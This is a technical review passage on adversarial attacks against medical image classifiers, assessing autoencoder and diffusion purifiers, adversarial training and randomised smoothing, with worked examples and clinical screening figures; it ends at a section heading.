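In *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect attacks that change the whole image. They cite earlier evidence that reconstruction error works poorly on medical images because images from different categories can be very similar. They therefore gave the autoencoder the Fourier transform of each brain scan instead of the scan itself. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, with broad ones for its overall shape and fine ones for its detail. Adversarial perturbations often add fine patterns that are weak in a smooth scan, so they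 may stand out more in this form.

The autoencoder, based on a U-Net, learned to reproduce the Fourier transforms of clean scans. Training it with mean squared error or either of two other losses gave broadly similar results. The researchers tested it as a defence for four classifiers that sort scans into four stages, from no dementia to moderate dementia. They used seven attacks, four of which manipulate wave patterns directly. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using the version trained with mean squared error.

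| Classifier | Clean images | Under attack, no alarm | Under attack, with alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network | 98.0% | 40.1% | 97.0% |
| Inception v3 | 91.3% | 48.8% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.7% | 47.1% | 91.2% |
| VGG-16 | 91.1% | 44.3% | 85.7% |

Two other detectors, which used the autoencoder's inner representation or its output instead of the reconstruction error, were only 50% to 69% accurate at the same budget.

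The accuracy figures with the alarm are hard to interpret because they seem to cover only the images that the alarm let through. An alarm that caught every attack but also rejected half of the clean scans could produce the same accuracy. Najafi and colleagues do not report how many clean scans their alarm rejected.

That number matters a great deal if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 10,000 scans have been altered, and the alarm catches all 10 but also goes off for 5% of clean scans. It would go off about 510 times, and only 2% of those alarms would be genuine. Staff who find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50 may start to ignore it. In the researchers' test set, 63% of the images were attacked, so even a fairly high rate of false alarms would have seemed minor.

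None of the seven attacks accounted for the alarm. An attacker who knew about the alarm could add the reconstruction error to the attack's loss and try to keep that error below the threshold, much as Yao and colleagues did to evade detectors that examine a network's features.

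## Attacks that take the autoencoder into account

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker ignored the autoencoder. An attacker who knows about it can do better, because an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer neural network, and FGSM and PGD work on any network whose gradient the attacker can compute. Autoencoder defences that looked strong when the attacker ignored them have lost much, and in some cases all, of their apparent protection when the attack took them into account.

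### Following the gradient through both networks

Let r be a denoiser, f the classifier behind it and y the correct label. The loss for an image x is then L(f(r(x)), y), and the chain rule of calculus gives its gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇ₓ L(f(r(x)), y) = Jᵀg

Here g is the classifier's gradient at the denoised image, and J is the denoiser's Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. An adaptive attack includes J, which a static attack leaves out. Including it shifts the attack away from changes the denoiser removes and towards changes it lets through. Software for training neural networks does this multiplication automatically.

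A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attacker can add only two patterns to an image, a fine grain and a faint, broad shading. One unit of grain raises the classifier's score by 5 and one unit of shading raises it by 1. The denoiser lets through a tenth of the grain and nine tenths of the shading. The attack has an L2 budget of 1, so a units of grain and b units of shading must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1.

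Without the denoiser, adding an amount a of grain and b of shading raises the score by 5a + b. If the attack's size is limited to a² + b² = 1, the best attack uses grain and shading in a ratio of 5 to 1 and raises the score by √(5² + 1²), or about 5.10. With the denoiser, the score rises by only 0.5a + 0.9b. The best attack then uses more shading than grain and raises the score by √(0.5² + 0.9²), or about 1.03.

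| Attack | Grain | Shading | Score change, no denoiser | Score change, with denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 0.98 | 0.20 | 5.10 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive | 0.49 | 0.87 | 3.30 | 1.03 |

If the image's score is 0.8 below the threshold for disease, the static attack fails and the system passes the test, but the adaptive attack changes the diagnosis within the same budget. The denoiser still helps, because it increases the size of the change needed to cross the threshold from 0.16 to 0.78.

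A denoiser can also make the system more vulnerable, because training on squared error hardly penalises high sensitivity in a single direction. Suppose the denoiser multiplied the shading by 6 instead of 0.9. The static attack would move the score by 1.67, which still looks like a large improvement on the 5.10 without a denoiser, but the adaptive attack would move it by 6.02.

### Digits, MagNet and the guided denoiser

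Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found this kind of reversal in real networks. Their four classifiers of handwritten digits misread almost every attacked digit. They trained an autoencoder to turn attacked digits back into the originals and to leave clean digits alone. With the autoencoder in front, the classifiers misread only 2% to 9% of the attacked digits, even when the autoencoder had trained on attacks against a different classifier. A standard DAE, trained only on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, did nearly as well, with error rates of 5% to 12%.

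Next they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network. Their attack looks for a small change that causes an error, and they tuned it to succeed about 99% of the time. A stronger defence is therefore one that requires larger changes. The table gives the average distortion, a measure of the change per pixel.

| Classifier | Alone | With the autoencoder | With a smoothness penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
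| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder corrected more than 90% of the errors caused by attacks on the classifier alone, but it made every system they tested easier to fool when the attack targeted the autoencoder and classifier together. A distortion of 0.038 was enough to fool the convolutional network with the autoencoder, compared with 0.095 without it. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more blind spots because it was trained without any knowledge of the classifier's task. They found the same weakness in the standard denoising autoencoder and attributed it to imperfect training.

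The last column shows their alternative, which drops the autoencoder and instead penalises each layer of the classifier for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. This made attacks somewhat harder but raised the convolutional network's error on clean digits from 0.9% to 1.2%. The digits were images of 784 pixels, which are much smaller and simpler than mammograms.

*MagNet* (2017) used detectors to reject images that lay far from normal data, and a "reformer" to push the remaining images back towards it, which was meant to remove perturbations too small to detect. Later that year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported attacks that defeated MagNet "with only a slight increase in distortion". The paper also showed that an existing attack, without modification, succeeded every time against APE-GAN, a similar defence that cleans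 images with a generative adversarial network instead of an autoencoder.

The high-level guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which introduced the logit loss, failed just as quickly. In 2018 Athalye and Carlini applied existing methods to the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%. Four years later, Kansal and colleagues adapted the denoiser for chest X-rays. Their test was static, so the 82% is no evidence that their system would withstand the kind of attack that broke the original.

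### A tumour detector built on a denoising encoder

Building the encoder into the classifier does not avoid the problem, because the gradient passes through the encoder too. Strauss and Kenyon (2021), in *Transfer Learning using Denoising Auto-Encoders for Cellular-Level Annotation of Tumor*, attacked such a design on lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. They trained a DAE to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 from images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network learned to find tumours from the encoder's internal representation rather than from cleaned images. It gives a tumour probability for each 4-by-4-pixel region, an area smaller than a cell.

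The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most of the tumour regions with few false alarms. A baseline model scored 27%. The detector scored 97% on unaltered images and 69% under an attack that followed the gradient through both networks. Random noise of the same size as the attack had almost no effect.

The attack was also smaller than the noise in the DAE's training. Its L2 norm was 25. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels has 786,432 values, so the training noise had a norm of about

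0.1 × √786,432 ≈ 89

An encoder that had learned to handle random changes of size 89 thus failed on a designed change of size 25. Spread evenly, the designed change comes to about seven grey levels per value. Strauss and Kenyon call it nearly invisible and argue that a pathologist would have read the slide the same way, but they did not ask any pathologists.

The researchers built a second detector on sparse coding, which describes an image with a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Under attack, its score fell from 94% to 65%. They consider this detector more robust because the perturbation showed traces of tissue cells, while the one against the DAE looked like a meaningless pattern. That may make its errors easier to interpret, but its score fell just as far as the DAE detector's. The attack was also indirect. The researchers altered the active features and rebuilt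 an image from them, but the detector might not recover the same features from that image. A more direct attack might lower the score further.

Attacks on one detector lowered the other's score by only 4% to 6%, so testing only with transferred attacks would have made both look safe. These scores all come from a single held-out slide and could be quite different on another. The comparison between the attack and random noise of equal size is more reliable because both were measured on the same slide.

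### Misleading gradients

An adaptive attack can also fail because it follows a bad gradient, which makes a weak defence look strong. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 grey levels. Pixels at 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so the gradient at 100 is zero and PGD can't tell which way to change the pixel. But a pixel at 105 becomes 112, so raising the input from 100 by five levels raises the output by 16, even though a zero gradient implies no change.

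The usual way round this is to run the real defence forwards but, when computing the gradient, replace the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation. A cleaned image normally resembles the original, so the simplest approximation assumes that the step changed nothing. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Keep It Real* that one group recommended JPEG compression as a very effective defence, until another group wrote a version of JPEG with usable gradients and bypassed the defence entirely. However, a poor approximation weakens the attack, and the tester may mistake that weakness for robustness.

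None of this does much to hinder an attack on an ordinary convolutional DAE, which has no rounding step and no randomness after training. Its exact gradient takes little more computation than the classifier's. Researchers who test such a defence only with static attacks could usually have run an adaptive attack on the same computer.

### Diffusion purification

Much recent work on purification uses diffusion models instead of autoencoders that clean an image in one pass. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the incoming image, gradually removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier.

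The protection has to come from the diffusion model, which rebuilds fine detail from what it has learned about typical images and may not rebuild the attacker's pattern. The common explanation, that the added noise overwhelms the perturbation, is not enough because random changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier weighted-sum example. A designed pattern can therefore survive noise several times larger at each pixel.

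In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show that the perturbation survives if too little noise is added, while too much changes the content of the image and makes the classifier get even clean images wrong. They therefore add more noise in the regions that most affect the classifier and less elsewhere. On a scan, those regions may well contain the lesion, which would then get more noise than the rest of the image.

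DiffPure withstood attacks much better than an autoencoder in the original tests. One test used face photographs, a classifier that detects smiles and an attack budget of 16/255. With a variational autoencoder as the purifier, accuracy was 93.6% on clean images and 0% under attack. With DiffPure, accuracy was 90% or 88% on clean images and 56% or 59% under attack, depending on the amount of noise.

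### Why the first tests were too generous

Attacking a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computation. Pei and colleagues ran one of their attacks for 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 runs of the purifier at each step. If a purifier passes the image through its network 100 times, an attack with these settings needs 400,000 forward and backward passes per image. Attacking an undefended classifier for 200 steps would need 200. Memory is also a problem, because software normally stores the intermediate results of every pass until it has computed the gradient.

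The DiffPure researchers saved memory by approximating the gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient by storing only the image after each pass and recalculating everything else when they need it. This takes longer, but the memory needed no longer grows with the number of passes. *ADBM* (2024) had already used full gradients with many attack steps. The table compares the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the collection of small everyday photographs.

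| Test | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Original paper, approximate gradient | 70.6% |
| *ADBM*, full gradient | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradient | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradient, average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |

The attacks take so much computation that researchers often test only 512 images. At that sample size, an accuracy near 45% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the three later figures are consistent with one another. The gap between them and the original 70.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

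Randomness also makes testing harder. DiffPure adds new noise on every run, so the same image comes out differently each time, and a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, computed perturbations for the same purifier with two different sets of random numbers and found that the perturbations had a correlation of only 0.08. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many runs, but the resulting perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best one for a given run.

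Liu and Wei then used the same random numbers in the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with averaged gradients and 23.7% with fixed random numbers. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, fixing the random numbers lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. They count only the lower figures as genuine robustness and attribute the rest of the accuracy to gradient masking.

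That is probably too strict for some real situations. A hospital would draw new random numbers for every scan, and an attacker with only one chance could not know them in advance. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one run to succeed. If a perturbation works on 30% of runs, three attempts give it a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital could average many runs to make the output more stable, but this did not make the attack harder in Du and colleagues' test. Averaging 50 purifications raised accuracy on clean images from 89% to 93% but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

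### Purified images and invented detail

Liu and Wei also found that purification moves an attacked image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and the SSIM fell from 0.965 to 0.796, so the purifier altered the photographs considerably more than the attack had.

The purifier protects the classifier differently, by giving nearly the same output for images that are close together when the random numbers are fixed. When it purified altered copies of one image, their typical distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24, which corresponds to gains well below 1 in the two-direction example. The classifier receives an image that has moved some way from the original, but the attacker has little influence over where it moves. A move that usually leaves a cat recognisable in a photograph might remove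 a four-pixel lesion from a scan.

Räber and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they placed image-compression autoencoders in front of ImageNet classifiers. Some of these autoencoders are trained only to keep the reconstruction error small. Others are also trained to produce realistic output, and they fill in plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, where compression has removed the real one. Under adaptive attacks at 4/255, a ResNet-50 kept 16.3% accuracy with one adjustable autoencoder at its less realistic setting and 34.5% at its more realistic one. With another design, the figures were 1.0% and 11.8%. At 16/255, no combination kept more than 8% accuracy.

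They looked for gradient masking and concluded that it did not explain the difference. They think the realistic versions do better partly because invented detail obscures the perturbation. This is an undesirable way for a diagnostic system to gain robustness, because the hallucination tests for restored scans are meant to detect invented detail.

Newer purifiers are faster and somewhat stronger. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise than earlier methods and uses a correction step to keep the result close to the incoming image. It reports 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and takes about one second to purify an image, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier method. Nguyen and colleagues say the method does not rely on masked gradients, but they suspect the extra noise helps to deceive white-box attacks. A test with fixed random numbers, like Liu and Wei's,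 would help to separate real robustness from this deception. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 36.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the best of the purifiers it compares. The two figures are hard to rank because the attacks and settings differ, but in both cases the classifier is wrong on more than half of the attacked images.

### Purification on medical images

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023) tried diffusion purification on small images of lymph-node tissue, half of them with metastatic cancer. PGD with a budget of 2/255 reduced a ResNet's accuracy from 87% to 6%, and purification brought it back to 75%. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to 87% after purification.

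Ankile and colleagues call their attacks adaptive but do not describe computing a gradient through the diffusion steps. They also report that adding noise without removing it raised accuracy under attack from 6% to 58%, which they attribute to the noise disrupting the perturbation. This suggests that the attack was static, with the same attacked images used for each defence. If so, the 75% is comparable to the early overestimates for DiffPure and would probably fall under a full-gradient attack.

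They also show a tissue sample in which purification destroyed some detail. Losing detail matters more here than in photographs of animals, because an image in this collection counts as cancerous if even one pixel in its central 32-by-32 region contains tumour. A purifier that redraws a few cells could therefore change the image's correct label.

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for diagnosis across five simulated institutions that did not share their images. They tested CLIPure, a purifier that leaves the pixels unchanged and adjusts CLIP's internal description of an image to make it more typical of clean images. The table gives accuracy for their most accurate training method under the strongest PGD attack.

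| Images | No attack | Attack, no purifier | Attack, with CLIPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organs in CT scans | 90.1% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| Bowel tissue | 84.7% | 12.4% | 19.2% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The budget for this attack was 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, which Fime and colleagues class as visible. At their weakest setting, 0.01, the purifier lowered accuracy on the CT scans from 77.0% to 73.8%. They do not describe recomputing the attacks with CLIPure in place, so even the small gains in the table may be overstated.

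Attackers can also use diffusion models. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had a diffusion model redraw each X-ray and adjusted the text input that guides it until the classifier made a mistake. This lowered the AUC of a 15-disease classifier to 0.444, worse than guessing. Smoothing the images raised it only to 0.458, and JPEG compression to 0.465.

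Neither of those filters is a diffusion purifier, so the experiment doesn't show how well one would do. A purifier may have difficulty because it moves an image towards typical images, and the attack's changes already come from a model that generates typical images. It may therefore leave them in place. A weakness of the attack is that it may sometimes change what the X-ray actually shows. In the multi-disease test, clinicians gave the same reading as before for only 73.8% of the altered X-rays, so the classifier may have been responding to a real change in the rest.

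## Adversarial training and certified smoothing

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are alternatives to filtering images before classification. Adversarial training teaches the classifier itself to diagnose attacked images. Classifiers trained this way keep much of their accuracy under strong attacks, but they make more mistakes on clean images. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the classifier's diagnoses of many noisy copies of an image. It comes with a proof that no attack can alter the result if it changes the image by less than a certain amount, but that amount is very small.

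### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging change within the budget, which Dong and colleagues write as a minimisation around a maximisation:

min over θ of E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)], with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with PGD. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for changes to the images that raise the current network's loss. The training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. PGD attacks the updated network on the next batch, so the network cannot memorise one set of attacked images. With ten PGD steps per batch, training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, but diagnosis takes no longer. The defence has no separate filter, so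 an ordinary white-box attack on the network already targets the whole defence.

Adversarial training forces the network to give up useful information. Suppose a disease makes every pixel of a 224-by-224 image one grey level brighter on average, while individual pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 50. A single pixel is almost useless for diagnosis, but the average of all 50,176 pixels has a standard deviation of only 50/224, or about 0.22 levels. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the healthy and diseased averages is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by four levels can shift the average by four, which reduces accuracy to practically zero. Adversarial training would teach the network to ignore the average, and without other evidence it could only guess.

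Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a disease changes no pixel by more than eight grey levels, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to four levels can turn a diseased image and its healthy counterpart into the same halfway image, which no classifier can label correctly in both cases.

### Fragile features in medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether real diagnostic networks depend on such fragile information. They used five sets of images from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical benchmark images, at 32 by 32 pixels. For each set they did the following:

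1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, pick a category at random. Use 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to make the network output that category.
3. Label the altered image with the random category. A specialist would see an unchanged image with what is often the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

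The visible anatomy is unrelated to the new labels, so the new network can learn only from the faint patterns that PGD added. It still reached 81.6% accuracy on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% on bowel tissue, where guessing gives 11%. The patterns therefore carry diagnostic information, even though people cannot see them.

This helps explain why the ordinary networks scored 0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, apart from a single breast ultrasound image that one of them got right. An attacker with that budget can change the fragile patterns to indicate another category, and together those patterns outweigh the visible evidence.

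Mouton and colleagues then trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's probabilities for the clean and attacked images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean images | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
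| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Organs in CT scans | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Bowel tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% |

On clean images, the ordinary networks scored 88.6% for bowel tissue and 82.9% for retinal scans. Adversarial training lowered these scores by 12 and 10 percentage points, and the drop ranged from 2 to 12 points across the five datasets. If the bowel tissue figures were ordinary accuracies, the adversarially trained network would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had altered more than about 18% of the images.

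Better performance on corrupted images may give a hospital a stronger reason to accept this drawback. On images with blur, noise, compression and other corruption, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal scans and from 24.9% to 45.8% for bowel tissue. Only the chest X-rays did not benefit. However, the ordinary networks had not trained on these kinds of corruption. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training them on such images could narrow the gap, and it would take much less computation than adversarial training.

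The small images may also make the networks look more robust than they would be in a clinic. In the earlier weighted-sum example, the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels, so the same limit on the change to each pixel could allow a more damaging attack on a full-sized scan.

### Earlier results on cancer images

*Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021) tried adversarial training on larger images. The networks were trained to detect cancer in lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. Each adversarial training batch was half clean images and half images attacked with PGD. The table gives accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.002, about half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

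| | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network, clean images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary network, PGD | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Adversarially trained network, PGD | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the attack budget was only about an eighth of the one Mouton and colleagues used. The benefit shrank as the attacks got larger. Training with too large a budget stopped the networks from learning and made them inaccurate even on clean images.

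Joel and colleagues also used adversarial attacks to identify images that the networks were more likely to misdiagnose. They measured the smallest change that would alter each diagnosis, then removed the 20% of images that were easiest to attack. Accuracy on the remaining clean images rose to 81.3% for CT, 80.1% for mammograms and 98.8% for MRI. These figures imply that the CT network was right about only 52% of the images removed, little better than chance. Joel and colleagues suggest sending such images to a radiologist.

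Adversarial training does not always work. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) tested it against universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. For retinal scans, retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 70.2% to 13.1%. For skin images, it made no marked difference. For chest X-rays, the rate fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the retrained network labelled most of the attacked images "normal". Joel and colleagues suggest that differences in the training procedure explain the mixed results.

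### Voting on noisy copies

All these robustness figures depend on the attacks that researchers happened to try. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and take the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning category and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then no change with an L2 size below

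R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the winner. R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the vote cannot change much. With two categories, the worst possible classifier switches its answer at a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winner's share of the vote falls from p_A to

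Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it also covers attackers who know everything about the system.

The guarantee is small for medical images. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

A change of 4/255 at every pixel of a 224-by-224 image has an L2 size of 224 × 4/255, or about 3.5, which is six times the certified radius of 0.58. Spread evenly over the image, a change the size of the radius is about two thirds of a grey level per pixel. The proof would therefore cover a change of 148 levels to a single pixel, but not a change of one level to every pixel, which was enough to defeat the ordinary networks in Ma and colleagues' tests. An attack outside the radius may still fail, but this isn't guaranteed.

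More copies would not help much. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the system estimates it from the votes, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same answer, one could conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993, with a 0.1% risk of error, which would give a radius of about 0.95. Reaching 3.5 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 235 grey levels on a 256-level scale. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, but noise far below this level would hide a small lesion.

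The classifier also has to handle noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. On ImageNet, it classified 49% of photographs correctly with a certificate at a radius of 0.5, and its accuracy without a certificate was 67%. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

### A denoiser makes smoothing practical

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, but most hospitals would not want to retrain a classifier on such images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier to clean each noisy copy of an image before classification. This raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 4% to 33% at a radius of about 0.5.

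Here the denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the system itself added, not the attacker's perturbation, and a standard denoising autoencoder learns to do this. The proof applies to the denoiser and classifier as one function, so an adaptive attack cannot change the prediction within the certified radius. A poor denoiser makes the votes less consistent and the radius smaller, but the proof still holds.

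Salman and colleagues first trained the denoiser on squared error, then fine-tuned it so that the classifier would assign the denoised image the same class as the original. When they treated the classifier as a closed commercial service and fine-tuned with surrogates instead, certified accuracy was still 31%. Kansal and colleagues' denoiser had transferred badly between classifiers, but they had trained it with a single surrogate to remove attacks rather than random noise.

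Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with an existing diffusion model and used a stronger classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 without retraining. Unlike diffusion purification, their method runs the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. This was more accurate than removing the noise gradually, probably because each further step adds new noise and destroys more of the image.

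Certification is slow. Carlini and colleagues report a time of 1.5 seconds per image, and they used 10,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph. If each copy takes 1.5 seconds, certifying one photograph takes about four hours on one graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that calculating part of the effect of the noise, instead of sampling it, makes certification nearly ten times as fast. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Laousy, Araujo and colleagues combined smoothing with diffusion denoisers to certify models that outline structures in scans. They describe this as the first attempt of its kind.

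### MedRDF: a vote without a certificate

Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, applied the voting idea to diagnosis. Their system makes 10,000 noisy copies of an image, cleans each with a median filter or Gaussian smoothing, and takes a majority vote of an existing classifier's predictions on the copies. If the vote is too close, it gives no answer. They chose these filters over a neural denoiser because they are faster. Processing one chest X-ray took 3.8 seconds.

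When classifying chest X-rays into three categories, a ResNet-50 scored 92.6% on clean images and 0% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. With MedRDF, using salt-and-pepper noise and a median filter, it scored 91.6% on clean images and 91.2% under attack. Adversarially trained networks scored between 61% and 74% under the same kind of attack.

The comparison is probably unfair to adversarial training, because Xu and colleagues appear to have computed the attacks on the classifier alone. At one noise setting, MedRDF's accuracy was 77.4% on clean X-rays and rose to 89.4% as the attack budget grew to 16/255. Accuracy should not rise if the attack targets the whole system, because an attacker with a larger budget can always make a smaller change or none, so the 91.2% is best read as accuracy under a static attack.

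MedRDF also gives each diagnosis a confidence score, the Robust Metric:

RM = K(n_A − n_B)/n

K is the number of categories, n is the number of copies, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of copies classified into the most common and second most common categories. If 7,000 of 10,000 copies are classified as pneumonia and 2,000 as normal, the score is 3 × (7,000 − 2,000)/10,000 = 1.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a three-category task, doctors accept predictions that score at least 1 and review the rest.

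This score measures how decisive the vote was, not how far an attacker would have to change the image to reverse it, so it does not prove robustness. A score of 1 can mean that the winner got 5/9 of the votes and the runner-up 2/9. If the noise was Gaussian with σ = 0.1, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified L2 radius of about 0.045 for those shares, while a change of 8/255 at every pixel has an L2 norm of 7. The formula does not apply to salt-and-pepper noise.

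The score is still useful for finding doubtful cases. With the ResNet-50, MedRDF misclassified 8.6% of clean X-rays, and a threshold of 1 would have sent most of these to a doctor. But for 1.4% of all the X-rays, the diagnosis was wrong and the score rated it as robust.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Even a genuine certificate shows only that the answer would not change if the image were altered within the certified radius. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns every image to the same category, which would receive a certificate for every image and be useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong answer. The certificate does help if the hospital knows that no attacker could have made a change larger than the radius, because the original image must then have received the same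 answer, although that answer may also have been wrong.

Denoising can cause such errors. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports that denoisers often change what an image shows when they clean its noisy copies. If a tumour is missing from most of the cleaned copies, the vote for "no disease" can be nearly unanimous, which produces a large certified radius.

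Smoothing also certifies only the predicted category. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, point out that an attack could leave the diagnosis correct but make the model far too confident or too unsure, which matters if doctors act on the confidence score. They propose a limit on the gap between confidence and accuracy under changes of up to 0.1 in L2. When they grouped predictions by confidence, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups if the test images resembled the earlier ones. The limit is not strictly proven, because they use the gradient at a single point to estimate how fast the confidence can change.

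A certificate can even guarantee a missed diagnosis. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a healthy scan "no disease" with a certified radius of 0.58. The certificate covers every image within that distance, including images of sick patients. A lesion of four pixels that is 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings changes the scan by only

√4 × 10/255 ≈ 0.08

The classifier would therefore still output "no disease" if the patient had that lesion. At the same brightness, a lesion would have to cover about 220 pixels to fall outside the certificate. A larger radius would protect against stronger attacks, but it would also guarantee that the classifier misses larger lesions.

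## What a wrong classification does in the clinic

The harm from a wrong classification depends on how a clinic uses the output. A screening programme might examine 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer, using a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Image corruption, perhaps from a noisier scanner setting, might then lower the sensitivity to 50% without changing the specificity.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 50% |
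| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 54 | 30 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 30 |
| Healthy people flagged | 994 | 994 |
| All people flagged | 1,048 | 1,024 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.8% |

The classifier misses five times as many cancers, but its accuracy hardly changes. The number of people flagged is no better as a warning, because it falls by only 24, and chance alone would make it vary by about 31 from one group of 10,000 people to the next. Staff would notice a fault that caused false alarms much sooner. If specificity fell to 50%, the classifier would flag almost 5,000 healthy people.

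### Queue, second reader, sole decision-maker

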